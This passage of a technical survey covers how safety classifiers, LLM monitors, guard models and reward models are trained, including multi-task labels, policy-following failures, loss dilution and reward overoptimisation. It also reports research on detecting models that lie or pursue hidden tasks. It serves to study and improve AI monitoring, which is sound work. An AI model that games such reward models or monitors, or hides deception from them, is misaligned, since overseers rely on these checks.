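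Adding safety labels may make a model slightly worse at finding names. GLiNER2 scored an F1 of 85.2 at this task on a Russian test set, while the version trained further on the six kinds of label scored 83.1, even though that training included finding names. The further training used a different mixture of data, so the result doesn't show that the safety labels caused the drop.

Extra labels can also affect the final verdict without improving the representation. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model with 0.3 billion parameters, trained on WildGuard's training data. GPT-4.1 added labels to this data for 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak techniques. GLiGuard combines its answers through fixed rules. For example, a prompt counts as unsafe if the model assigns it any category of harm, even if the main safety label is "safe".

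Such a rule can only raise recall, but it can also add false alarms. If the safety label and the harm categories each wrongly flag 5% of harmless prompts, the combined rule flags between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Another rule treats every refusal as safe, which would let through a partial refusal that contains harmful material. Zaratiana and colleagues got the best average F1 by combining the safety label with the harm categories and leaving out the jailbreak rule. Their ablation varies the rules but not the training labels, so it does not measure the benefit of learning the labels together.

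### False alarms about identity groups

An average score can hide errors that mainly affect certain groups. In a public dataset of 1.8 million online comments, about 8% are toxic, but close to 20% of those labelled as mentioning gay or Black people are. A classifier can therefore lower its training loss by treating the mention of a group as evidence of toxicity, and it will then flag harmless comments such as "I am a gay person, ask me anything".

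In *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019) tried to prevent this by training a recurrent network to predict both a comment's toxicity and which of nine identities it mentions. They measured false alarms for a group by calculating AUC on only the harmless comments that mention the group and the toxic comments that do not. This AUC falls when the classifier gives harmless comments high toxicity scores because they mention the group.

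They also calculated an AUC for each of the nine groups, using only the comments that mention that group, and averaged the results with the most weight on the group with the lowest AUC.

| What the network predicts | Overall AUC | Average over identity groups | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | 0.9696 | 0.9322 | 0.66 |
| Toxicity and its subtypes, such as threats | 0.9693 | 0.9317 | 0.65 |
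| Toxicity and identities | 0.9709 | 0.9407 | 0.71 |

Training the classifier to predict identities as well barely changed the overall AUC, but it raised the AUC for false alarms by about 5% to 7% on comments about gay, Black, Muslim and Jewish people. Someone comparing only overall AUC would have missed most of this improvement, and could miss a deterioration just as easily.

The improvement may not come from the identity labels, however. When training the joint model, Vaidya and colleagues gave triple weight to harmless comments that mention an identity. This increases the penalty for the false alarms they wanted to reduce, and an engineer could do the same with a single-task network. The network that predicts subtypes has the same structure and showed no gain, so it could serve as a control if its loss had the same weights, but they do not specify whether it did. It is also unclear why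 an identity task would help by itself, since it makes the shared layers represent the identity, and the toxicity head can still use that information.

A later study, *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection* (2021), did find a small benefit from subtypes. Joint training on toxicity and its subtypes raised a recurrent network's overall AUC by 0.26% and its average AUC within identity groups by 0.14%. The measure of false alarms improved for only six of the nine groups. Rao and colleagues and O'Neill and colleagues compare their joint and single-task guard models by F1 alone, so we cannot tell from their results whether joint training changed how often false alarms occurred for any particular group.

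## Mixing safety classification with general instruction data

Companies that build chatbots already fine-tune them on instruction data, which pairs requests with good responses. They could add examples labelled for safety to this data instead of building a separate guard model. The chatbot might then classify well and adapt more easily to new safety policies, but learning one task could also make it worse at the other.

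Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, tested this on Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. Their main training set has 50,000 synthetic conversations in which the user either wants help with hacking, fraud or similar harm, or has a legitimate question about computer security. The prompt states a policy, includes the conversation and asks for a "1" if it matches the policy and a "0" if not. The loss covers only this one-token answer. (A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of one.) The classifier's score is

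s = P(1) / (P(1) + P(0))

If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "0" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75.

Training on these labels alone did not measurably lower the model's scores on two tests of general ability, but the model partly stopped following its prompt on texts like those in the training set. After 42,000 examples, Qwen3-8B scored 0.856 on IFEval, which tests whether responses obey instructions such as a word limit, compared with 0.854 before. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, it scored 0.596, compared with 0.595. Both changes are within the margin of error. Neither test uses texts like those in the training set, so the scores don't reflect the problem with following prompts.

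### Two failures to follow the prompt

Martin and Roger call the first failure overflowing, in which the model applies a broader rule than the prompt states. After training with a prompt about cyberattacks, it also flagged conversations about chemical weapons and misinformation. The other failure is sticking, in which the model keeps answering the old question when it gets a new one. When the new prompt asked whether the user was French, the model still answered "yes" to conversations about cyberattacks, though it had answered correctly before the training.

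The training data allow both failures because no example penalises them. A model could learn to answer the question in the prompt, to flag anything harmful, or to flag cyberattacks whatever the question is.

| Conversation | Question | Answer the question | Flag any harm | Always flag cyberattacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack | Is this a cyberattack? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless security question | Is this a cyberattack? | No | No | No |
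| Chemical weapon | Is this a cyberattack? | No | Yes | No |
| Cyberattack, user not French | Is the user French? | No | Yes | Yes |

The training set contains only conversations like those in the first two rows, where all three rules give the same answers and therefore have the same loss. Caruana's artificial tasks also had several equally good solutions, and a second task determined which one the network learned. Here the answer to the second task would have to depend on the prompt.

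Some of the overflowing may come from the wording of the policy. The prompt that Martin and Roger publish for the cyber data begins with an instruction to block requests "seeking to harm systems or people", which could reasonably include requests about chemical weapons. If they used that prompt in this test, the model was not entirely wrong to block those requests.

They also found that rewording the classification prompt did not change performance, and they take this as a sign that the model had become better at the task in general. However, a model that ignored the prompt would pass the same test. Performance also stayed the same when the prompt asked for "yes" or "no" instead of "1" or "0", which is more informative because the model must still read the part of the prompt that sets the answer format.

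Sticking also occurs with labels other than safety labels and in models other than Qwen3. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four older models that their developers had fine-tuned to grade chatbot answers. They asked two of these judges to detect toxic content, once with a prompt about toxicity and once with the judge's usual prompt. Auto-J had an F1 of 52.2 with the toxicity prompt and 51.2 with its usual one. Prometheus scored 58.1 with the toxicity prompt and 61.9 with its usual one. GPT-4 scored 82.8. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for a single task.

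Sticking seems to occur only on texts that resemble the training data. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), a study of narrowly fine-tuned models, reports that training on code, mathematics or poetry does not make a model produce these when someone asks for a recipe. An operator who changes the policy usually applies it to the same kind of traffic as before, where sticking is most likely. A test on unfamiliar texts may therefore miss the problem.

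### Instruction training after classification

Martin and Roger next trained the classifiers on instruction data. This largely corrected both failures, with only slightly worse performance on the original cyber task. They used only one new question to demonstrate sticking and one narrow policy to demonstrate overflowing, so it is not clear how well the correction would work for other policies.

Instruction data may have improved the results because every request needs a different response, so a model that ignores the request has a high loss. Another possible reason is that the data pulled the model back towards its earlier behaviour. Martin and Roger took the requests from a public dataset but replaced the responses, which other models had written, with new ones from the Qwen3 model. Training on these responses teaches the classifier to behave more like the original model, which answered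 the question about French users correctly. Using responses from another source would help separate the two explanations, though it would also teach the model a new style.

The source of the responses may also explain why this stage did so little damage. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) describes finished guard models that became vulnerable after fine-tuning on only 2,000 ordinary instruction examples that the models had not written themselves.

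### Loss dilution in mixed batches

Martin and Roger found that shuffling the labels and the instruction data together, although simpler, weakened the effect of the labels. Their 3,000 labelled examples came from a different task, deciding whether an AI system had done something dangerous that nobody had asked for. The instruction data consisted of 200,000 responses averaging about 4,000 tokens each.

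| | Safety labels | Instruction responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples | 3,000 | 200,000 |
| Tokens that count towards the loss | 3,000 | 800,000,000 |
| Share of examples | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| Share of tokens | 0.0004% | 99.9996% |

The usual training loss is the average over all the tokens in a batch. With batches of 64 examples, a typical mixed batch has one single-token label and 63 responses, or about 252,000 tokens. The label therefore has a weight of 1/252,000. In a batch of 64 labels it would have a weight of 1/64, almost 4,000 times as much. In MT-DNN, a task's weight depended on how often the program sampled it. Here the weight also depends on the length of the task's answers.

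The first remedy is to train on all the labels before any of the instruction data. One pass then consists of about 47 batches of labels followed by about 3,125 batches of responses. At all three model sizes, the resulting model classified about as well as one trained on the labels alone, and better than one trained on the shuffled mixture. The instruction data therefore helped the model follow new prompts with little loss of accuracy, but did not make it a more accurate classifier.

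The second remedy keeps the data mixed but multiplies the loss on each label by a constant w. The loss for a batch is then

L = (w × sum of label losses + sum of response-token losses) / number of tokens

Martin and Roger used w = 125 with the 8-billion-parameter model and found that this also counteracted the dilution. Such a small weight is surprisingly sufficient, since it raises the label's share in the typical mixed batch only to about 0.05%. To give a label as much weight as one average response, w would have to be about 4,000.

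A likely explanation is again that the model wrote the responses itself. If a model samples responses from its own probabilities, the gradients of their loss average to zero until the model changes. The responses then add a lot of noise to each training step but move the model little in any consistent direction, whereas the labels consistently move it towards better classification. With responses from people or other models, 125 might not be enough.

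It is also uncertain how long the effect of training on labels first lasts. As Martin and Roger added more instruction data, the effect faded more in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the largest one. They did not repeat the runs on the largest model, so the difference may be partly due to chance. The comparison with the shuffled mixture may also be somewhat unfair, because they chose the learning rate that worked best for training on the labelled task alone. Their own tests showed that the best rate depends on the mixture of data.

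Their evidence on the two failures comes from training in sequence. It does not show whether a jointly trained model with a larger label weight would also avoid overflowing and sticking, though the instruction data in the mixture would keep training it to use the prompt.

### Transfer to other classification tasks

Training on one classification task can help with another that the model has never seen. Martin and Roger compare the gain with what training on the new task itself would achieve:

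share of the gain = (AUC after other training − AUC before) / (AUC after training on the task − AUC before)

For example, if the AUC is 0.70 before training and 0.90 after training on the new task, a model that reaches 0.85 by training on other labels has achieved 75% of the gain. Training on the cyber labels achieved 75% of the gain in spotting dangerous actions that nobody had requested. Labels for chemical harm and film-review sentiment helped less, as the shared-features account predicts for less closely related tasks.

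Labels from a related task can also supplement scarce data. Martin and Roger combined labels for dangerous actions with cyber labels, giving each set its own prompt. Performance on the dangerous-action task was still improving when there were 14 cyber examples for every dangerous-action example, and the resulting model did not detect only cyber harm.

Shared features may not explain all of this transfer. Training on the film-review labels also helped unexpectedly on another test, finding signs of an unrelated hidden task in a model's written reasoning. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the original model's poor calibration on that test. But their performance measure, like AUC, ignores calibration, so the training must also have improved how the model ranked examples. It may have taught the model to use the one-token answer format better, whatever the subject.

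Transfer can also be weak between tasks that seem similar. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes an experiment in which researchers got language models to lie in 12 settings, then fine-tuned the same models to classify whether they had lied. AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Larger models that were prompted but not fine-tuned often did better.

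### When the model reasons first

Training on one-token labels also helped when the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 100. Qwen3-8B's AUC with reasoning rose from 0.84 to 0.94 after training on the cyber labels alone. The training examples contained no reasoning, so the gain must come from parameters that both ways of answering share.

To find the source of the gain, Martin and Roger had the model reason about each text eight times. After training directly on the task, the model mentioned the suspicious evidence in nearly all eight attempts, while the original model mentioned it only sometimes. When the evidence was mentioned, the trained model was also more likely than the original to give a high score. Scores for harmless texts rose slightly but stayed well below the threshold of 50.

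Martin and Roger compared this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its reasoning and gets a reward if its score falls on the right side of 50. Training on one-token labels worked about as well, and training on the labels first and then using reinforcement learning produced the best model. They acknowledge that they had not tuned the reinforcement learning much. In another experiment, they had the model reason before labelling the data itself, then trained it to give the same labels in one token. After five rounds, it performed almost as well as a model trained on the true labels.

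Transfer also occurs in the opposite direction. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on WildGuard's data. A version trained only to answer directly had an average F1 of 83.2 on standard safety tests. A version trained with reasoning on half of the examples and without it on the other half scored 84.7 when it answered directly. The gain is small but larger than the usual variation of less than 0.5 points between repeated tests of the same model.

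Martin and Roger's results come almost entirely from Qwen3, a family of models that can answer with or without reasoning. They also ran a preliminary test on GPT-OSS-20B, which always reasons by default. Training on one-token labels greatly improved its answers without reasoning, which had started at or below chance, but had only a small and inconsistent effect on its answers with reasoning.

The experiments covered few tasks, and the conversations about cyber and chemical harm were easier to classify than real traffic because they were generated with a prompt for clear-cut cases. All training used rank-32 LoRA adapters. Training all the parameters might cause more forgetting, or fit both kinds of data better.

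### Guard models trained on other kinds of data

Some developers of guard models have compared versions trained with and without data from outside safety. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on their safety dataset, either alone or together with 1,080 topic-following dialogues. In these dialogues, a chatbot has a list of rules about what it may discuss, and the model must decide for every user message whether to answer or to steer the conversation back. The table shows F1 on tests from other sources and on four categories of harm missing from the training policy.

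| Test | Safety data | Safety and topic-following data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| WildGuardTest, responses | 75.7 | 77.5 |
| XSTest, responses | 88.3 | 86.2 |
| New category: financial advice | 72.2 | 74.8 |
| New category: legal advice | 87.5 | 89.0 |
| New category: medical advice | 89.5 | 94.1 |
| New category: sexual or disturbing images | 69.9 | 77.2 |

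On the four standard tests, two scores rose and two fell, and the average rose by only 0.8 points. On the new categories, all four scores rose, by 4.0 points on average. This pattern would be expected if the extra data mainly teach the model to read the policy, because a model can do well on a familiar policy without reading it, but not on a new one. The evidence is limited because a language model wrote the test prompts for the new categories, and because topic-following is itself a form of classification and is much closer to safety labelling than general instruction data are.

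Sreedhar and colleagues found a similar effect in guard models that reason before giving a verdict. Adding topic-following data raised the average F1 on custom policies from 87.1 to 89.3 with WildGuard's data and from 86.1 to 87.2 with the Aegis data. The first comparison probably overstates the gain, because 87.1 matches the score of a model trained on only 5,000 safety examples, while the model trained on the full set scored 87.8. NVIDIA has since published a guard model, Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B, which *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes as trained on both safety and topic-following data.

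Varying the question while keeping the text the same also makes the prompt matter. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) describes a guard model with 3 billion parameters that answers yes-or-no questions about a text or image. Its training data pair each harmful text with questions about the harm it contains and with questions about other harms, for which the correct answer is "no". A model that answers "yes" whenever it finds any harm gets the second kind of question wrong, which should discourage overflowing. The developers also generated 4.4 million examples with questions about closely related categories.

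The texts used to test versions of the model all contain some kind of harm, though not always the kind in the question. Readers can calculate the false positive rates in the table from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Model | Recall | F1 | False positive rate (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public data only | 46.0% | 61.1 | 8% |
| Public and generated data | 95.0% | 84.4 | 50% |
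| Public and generated data, merged with 10% instruction model | 95.7% | 84.6 | 50% |
| Final merged model | 85.7% | 88.7 | 12% |

The generated examples raised F1 considerably, but the model then answered "yes" for about half of the texts whose harm did not match the question. Contrasting questions alone therefore did not prevent overflowing. The final model combines the weights of three trained models: 60% from the one with generated data, 30% from the one with public data only, and 10% from an ordinary instruction model.

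Calvi and colleagues say the merge shows that general instruction-following ability transfers to safety classification, but the direct evidence is modest. Merging in the instruction model improved F1 by 4.2 points for the model trained on public data and by 0.2 for the one with generated data. On a standard safety test, the changes were 0 and 0.3 points, respectively. Most of the final model's lower false positive rate probably comes from the part trained on public data, but there was no version without the instruction model to confirm this. The merge also cannot show what joint training would have done, because it combines models after training.

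The same work provides some evidence on whether LoRA affects the results. On the standard test, F1 was 87.1 with LoRA and 87.8 when all the parameters were trained. On the matching test, it was 84.4 with LoRA and 83.9 with full training. Calvi and colleagues consider these differences insignificant, but they did not test what happens when instruction training follows.

Image guard models have similar trouble when the policy changes. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), models trained on a very permissive or otherwise extreme policy did much worse under other policies. Under the most permissive policy, every image was safe, so the model could learn to always give the same answer. Reinforcement learning on the same data improved both safety and general scores.

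*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that more training data is not enough to make an image guard model follow a new policy. The paper's gains came from showing the model the same image under two policies, one that allows the image and one that blocks it. Presenting policies in random order and form during training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 by 7.2 points but lowered a measure of how well it adapted to policy changes by 9.7 points, so average F1 can rise while the model gets worse at following the prompt.

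### Why correlated scores do not show that joint training helps

Another possible argument for joint training is that more capable models tend to do better on safety tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this tendency in three steps in *Safetywashing*.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put each benchmark on the same scale.
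2. They found the weighted sum of these scores that varies most between models and used it as each model's capability score. It accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the benchmark scores.
3. For each safety benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation with the capability score. This compares only the order of the models, and it is 100% if both scores put them in the same order.

The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, two benchmarks that measure how people or a judge model rate a chatbot's answers. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low. The correlations with training compute were almost the same, at 79.8% and 61.5%. Ren and colleagues also found high correlations for many other safety benchmarks, and they warn that developers could present an ordinary gain in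 capability as progress on safety.

These correlations come from comparing models that also differ in size, training data and computation, so they cannot replace a comparison with a single-task baseline. The following made-up scores show how they can mislead. Suppose developers add instruction data to the training of three safety classifiers, and this makes each one more capable but worse at safety classification.

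| Model | Capability before | Safety before | Capability after | Safety after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 40 | 70 | 45 | 65 |
| Medium | 60 | 80 | 65 | 75 |
| Large | 80 | 90 | 85 | 85 |

The correlation between capability and safety is 100% both before and after adding the instruction data, because the larger model is always better at both. Yet the instruction data reduced every safety score by 5 points. Conversely, joint training could help every model even if capability and safety were uncorrelated across models.

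MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena also measure the quality of answers, not how well a model detects harmful text, so they are only indirectly relevant to guard models. The correlations are more useful as a warning about comparing guard models built on different base models. If one developer adds instruction data and also starts from a more capable base model, a better safety score may come entirely from the base model.

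## Safety judgements that share a network with text generation

Developers usually build a model that judges responses from a language model that generates text. They can fine-tune the language model to score text, and either let its ability to generate text decay or keep training it as an auxiliary task. They can also leave the language model unchanged and attach a small classifier to its activations.

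### How a language model becomes a reward model

To make a reward model, an engineer replaces a language model's output layer, which predicts the next token, with a scoring head. In the simplest version the head is a list of weights u, and the score of response y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

where h(x, y) is the representation once the model has read the prompt and the whole response. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, of which annotators preferred one (y_c) and rejected the other (y_r). The usual loss is

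L_reward = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the first response is better. If the preferred response scores 1.5 and the other 0.5, this probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Adding 10 to every score changes neither the probability nor the loss, so a reward model ranks responses but has no built-in threshold above which a response is acceptable.

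A developer can have a chatbot write many responses and keep the one that a reward model scores highest, or train the chatbot by reinforcement learning to write responses that score highly. Because both methods search for high scores, they also find responses that the reward model scores too highly. Past some point the scores keep rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

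### What a random head does to good features

Because the scoring head starts with random weights, fine-tuning can damage the layers below it. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains why for linear networks.

Suppose a model scores a comment as v × (b₁ × insults + b₂ × threats). Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to their correct value, 1, and the correct value for the head, v, is 2. The only training comment contains one insult and no threats, and its label is 2. If we freeze b₁ and b₂ and train only the head, v becomes 2 and the model also scores threats correctly.

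If we train everything from v = 0 with very small steps, v and b₁ rise together until their product is 2, at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. But b₂ stays at 1, because the training comment contains no threats and so the gradient for b₂ is zero. The model now fits the training data perfectly but gives a threat a weight of 1.25 instead of the correct 2. Starting from v = 2 avoids the problem, because the loss is already zero and training leaves the weights unchanged.

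Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with training only the head on ten image datasets with a shift between training and test data. Full fine-tuning gave 85% accuracy in distribution and 59% out of distribution, while training only the head gave 83% and 66%. Training the head first and then the whole network beat full fine-tuning by about 1% in distribution and 10% out of distribution. It also changed the features 10 to 100 times less than full fine-tuning did. Full fine-tuning could still be the better choice when the pretrained features were mediocre or the test data were close to the training data.

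### The Generalizable Reward Model

Another way to protect the features is to keep giving the network a task that needs them. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the language model's output layer and added a scoring head beside it, so that both read the same representation. They call the result GRM. Its loss is

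L = (1 − α) L_reward + α L_reg

where L_reg is a text-generation loss on the same preference data. They tried three forms of it, with π(y|x) as the probability that the language head gives to response y, and β = 0.1.

- The first trains the model to write the preferred response: −log σ(β log π(y_c|x)).
- The second trains it to find the preferred response more probable than the rejected one: −log σ(β log π(y_c|x) − β log π(y_r|x)).
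- The third is the same as the second, except that it divides each probability by the one the original model gave. This is the loss of DPO (direct preference optimisation), a common method for training chatbots on preferences without a separate reward model.

Yang and colleagues motivate these terms by imagining an opponent, a text generator optimised to get high scores while staying close to the original model. The best such opponent has a known formula, which multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the result. Substituting this formula into the training objective gives the first and third losses above. Yang and colleagues then replace the opponent with the language head, which is only loosely tied to the scores, so the derivation is a reason to try the method but not a guarantee that it works.

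The text-generation term is a small part of the total loss. For a 100-token response with a log-probability of −100, the first form comes to about 10. With the default α of 0.01, this adds about 0.1 to the loss, whereas L_reward starts at about 0.69, its value when both responses score the same.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model picked the preferred response. All the models start from Gemma, a language model with 2 billion parameters. GRM uses the first form of L_reg. The training data comes from Unified-Feedback, and the other two tests are out of distribution. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

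| Training pairs | Model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | Only the head trained | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary reward model | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Only the head trained | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary reward model | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
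| 400,000 | Only the head trained | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary reward model | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

GRM did better than the ordinary reward model in every comparison, mostly by a wider margin out of distribution. Its advantage on familiar data shrank from 2.9 points to 1.1 as the training set grew, as one would expect if GRM limits overfitting. On HHH-Alignment, the advantage hardly shrank, from 6.8 points to 6.4.

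Yang and colleagues take the results with 8,000 pairs to confirm that a random head distorts features in reward models too. The support is weak, because freezing the features beat ordinary fine-tuning on HHH-Alignment but only matched it on MT-Bench.

For safety in particular, the best evidence is the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

| Base model | Training pairs | Ordinary reward model | GRM |
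| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 40,000 | 59.9 | 69.5 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 400,000 | 73.8 | 77.9 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 40,000 | 74.7 | 83.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 400,000 | 86.7 | 85.8 |

The gain is large with 40,000 pairs, but with 400,000 pairs it disappears for the bigger model. These runs used LoRA. In a separate test with all parameters trained, an 8-billion-parameter GRM scored 89.4 on safety, compared with 87.8 for another group's reward model built from the same base model and data.

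### Why the text-generation loss helps

The preferred responses could help because they are more examples of good answers. To check this, Yang and colleagues replaced them in L_reg with ordinary web pages, papers and books, which carry no information about what annotators prefer. With 40,000 pairs, this version scored 74.5 on HHH-Alignment, about halfway between the ordinary reward model and GRM. With 400,000 pairs, it was about as good as GRM. So much of the benefit comes from generating text of any kind, which fits the idea that the task preserves useful features.

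Generic regularisation of the scores helped much less. With 40,000 pairs, softening the labels gave 68.8 on HHH-Alignment, and requiring a larger gap between clearly different responses gave 69.8, both slightly below the ordinary reward model's 70.3. Averaging three separately trained reward models gave 72.2. These controls suggest that the text-generation loss has an effect that a penalty on overconfident scores does not. The missing comparison is with Kumar and colleagues' remedy of training the head first, which would need no second task. If that remedy produced most of the same improvement, the case for joint training would be much weaker.

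GRM was also more resistant to overoptimisation. Yang and colleagues used an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, to label 20,000 pairs. They then trained new reward models on those labels and used the labelling model's scores as a stand-in for true quality. Picking the best of up to 405 responses with a 7-billion-parameter GRM raised this quality score by 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. During reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward models, the quality score started to fall early on while the reward models' own scores kept rising. With GRM, both kept rising. GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, also preferred the chatbots trained with GRM, in 68 and 73 of 100 comparisons for the two base models.

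### When the score comes from the model's own probabilities

A language model can also judge text without a scoring head. The implicit reward of a response is

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where π_ref is the model before training. A response scores highly if training has made the model more likely to write it. Training with DPO produces such a reward model as a by-product.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which have a scoring head. Both used the same base models, data and loss, and differed only in where the score came from. Other researchers had found that implicit models generalise worse. A popular explanation was that generating answers conflicts with judging them, because an implicit model has to raise the probability of good answers to score them well, and writing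 a good answer is often harder than recognising one.

Razin and colleagues prove that this explanation fails. Suppose a model writes a correct solution once in a billion attempts. If we multiply the probability of every correct solution by 2.7 and rescale so that all probabilities sum to one, every correct solution has an implicit reward higher than every incorrect one by β. The model then judges perfectly, but it still writes a correct solution less than three times in a billion attempts.

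They confirmed this with the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. An implicit reward model with a billion parameters told correct from incorrect routes with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, but wrote no correct routes itself. The explicit model's accuracy was 98.0%.

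Their own explanation is that implicit models depend too much on the exact words. Suppose the training data prefer "Yes" to "No", and we then ask the model to choose between "Sure" and "Nope". Assume also that the representation stays fixed and only the last layer learns. Each token has its own list of weights in the output layer of a language model. Training on "Yes" and "No" changes only those two lists, so the difference between the rewards of "Sure" and "Nope" stays at zero however long training lasts. An explicit model reads the response before scoring it. If the representation of "Sure" is close to that of "Yes", its score rises too. One training step changes the explicit score of a new response by an amount proportional to

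h_new · (h_c − h_r)

where h_c and h_r are the representations of the preferred and rejected responses.

With longer responses, training can even move the implicit score in the wrong direction. Words that fit the same place in a sentence share a fixed amount of probability, so making one way of agreeing more likely can make another less likely. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit models to prefer four statements of agreement to four of disagreement. Both kinds of model were always right on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time.

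Results on realistic data were less one-sided. Each figure is the average accuracy of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General chat | Same source | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | Same source | 0.971 | 0.972 |
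| Mathematics | Mathematics in other wording | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

Explicit models generalised much better to new wording, but implicit models trained on chat did better on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not settle why. For a safety classifier, rewording is probably the more pressing danger, since an attacker can easily rephrase a harmful request.

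These findings are compatible with GRM's success. GRM is an explicit reward model by Razin and colleagues' definition because its score comes from the scoring head, even though its language head affects the shared layers during training. According to their analysis, an explicit model generalises only as well as its representation allows, and the text-generation loss is meant to protect that representation.

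One of Yang and colleagues' results is consistent with this. With 40,000 pairs, the DPO form of L_reg, which trains the language head as an implicit reward model, raised HHH-Alignment only to 71.6, compared with 78.7 for the form that trains the head to write the preferred response. The DPO loss may have made the shared layers somewhat dependent on exact words, but nobody has tested this, and with 400,000 pairs the two forms did about equally well.

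### Verifiers that also learn to write solutions

Joint training of this kind predates GRM. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to judge whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct.

1. They fine-tuned a generator on 7,500 problems with solutions written by people.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a program labelled each one by whether its final answer was right.
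3. They trained a verifier on these labels and, at the same time, on predicting the text of the human solutions, with equal weight on both losses.

The scoring head used only two trained numbers, one to scale and one to shift the output for a single token reserved for scoring. The model could still use its other outputs to predict text.

Cobbe and colleagues compared this verifier with one trained only on the labels, and call the text-prediction loss "a strict improvement". They plot the result but give no numbers. They suggest that modelling the language of solutions better should help the verifier tell them apart. But the joint verifier was also trained on far more correct human solutions, because the equal mix repeated each one 100 times. A control that predicted unrelated text, like the one for GRM, would have separated the two explanations.

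Regularisation may also have contributed. By default, the verifier predicted after every token whether the solution would be correct. A verifier that made only one prediction, at the end, soon overfitted and did worse. Adding dropout, a standard regulariser that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised its performance to about that of the default verifier. So in this case a generic regulariser could replace the extra predictions, although Cobbe and colleagues did not test whether it could also replace the text-prediction loss.

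The experiment used separate networks for the generator and the verifier because the generator's training had to stop after two passes through the data. With more training, its solutions became too similar to one another. The experiment therefore shows that learning to generate text can help a verifier, but not that one network can do both jobs well.

### Reusing a generator's features in a safety classifier

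A chatbot has already computed a detailed representation of a prompt by the time it starts to answer, and a separate guard model repeats much of that work. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured how much a company could save by classifying from the chatbot's own representation. They estimate that guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

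Researchers trained classifiers to detect requests for help with biological weapons, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts and models from the older Claude 3 Sonnet family. The simplest classifiers were linear probes. One averaged the model's internal values over the whole prompt, so a short dangerous passage in a long text had little effect on the result. Another scored every token and kept a moving average that gave each new score half the weight. If five tokens in a row score 0.9 in a 1,000-token prompt and the rest score 0, the moving average peaks at 0.87, while the plain average is 0.0045. A third probe read the internal values after a question about whether the text was harmful had been added to the prompt.

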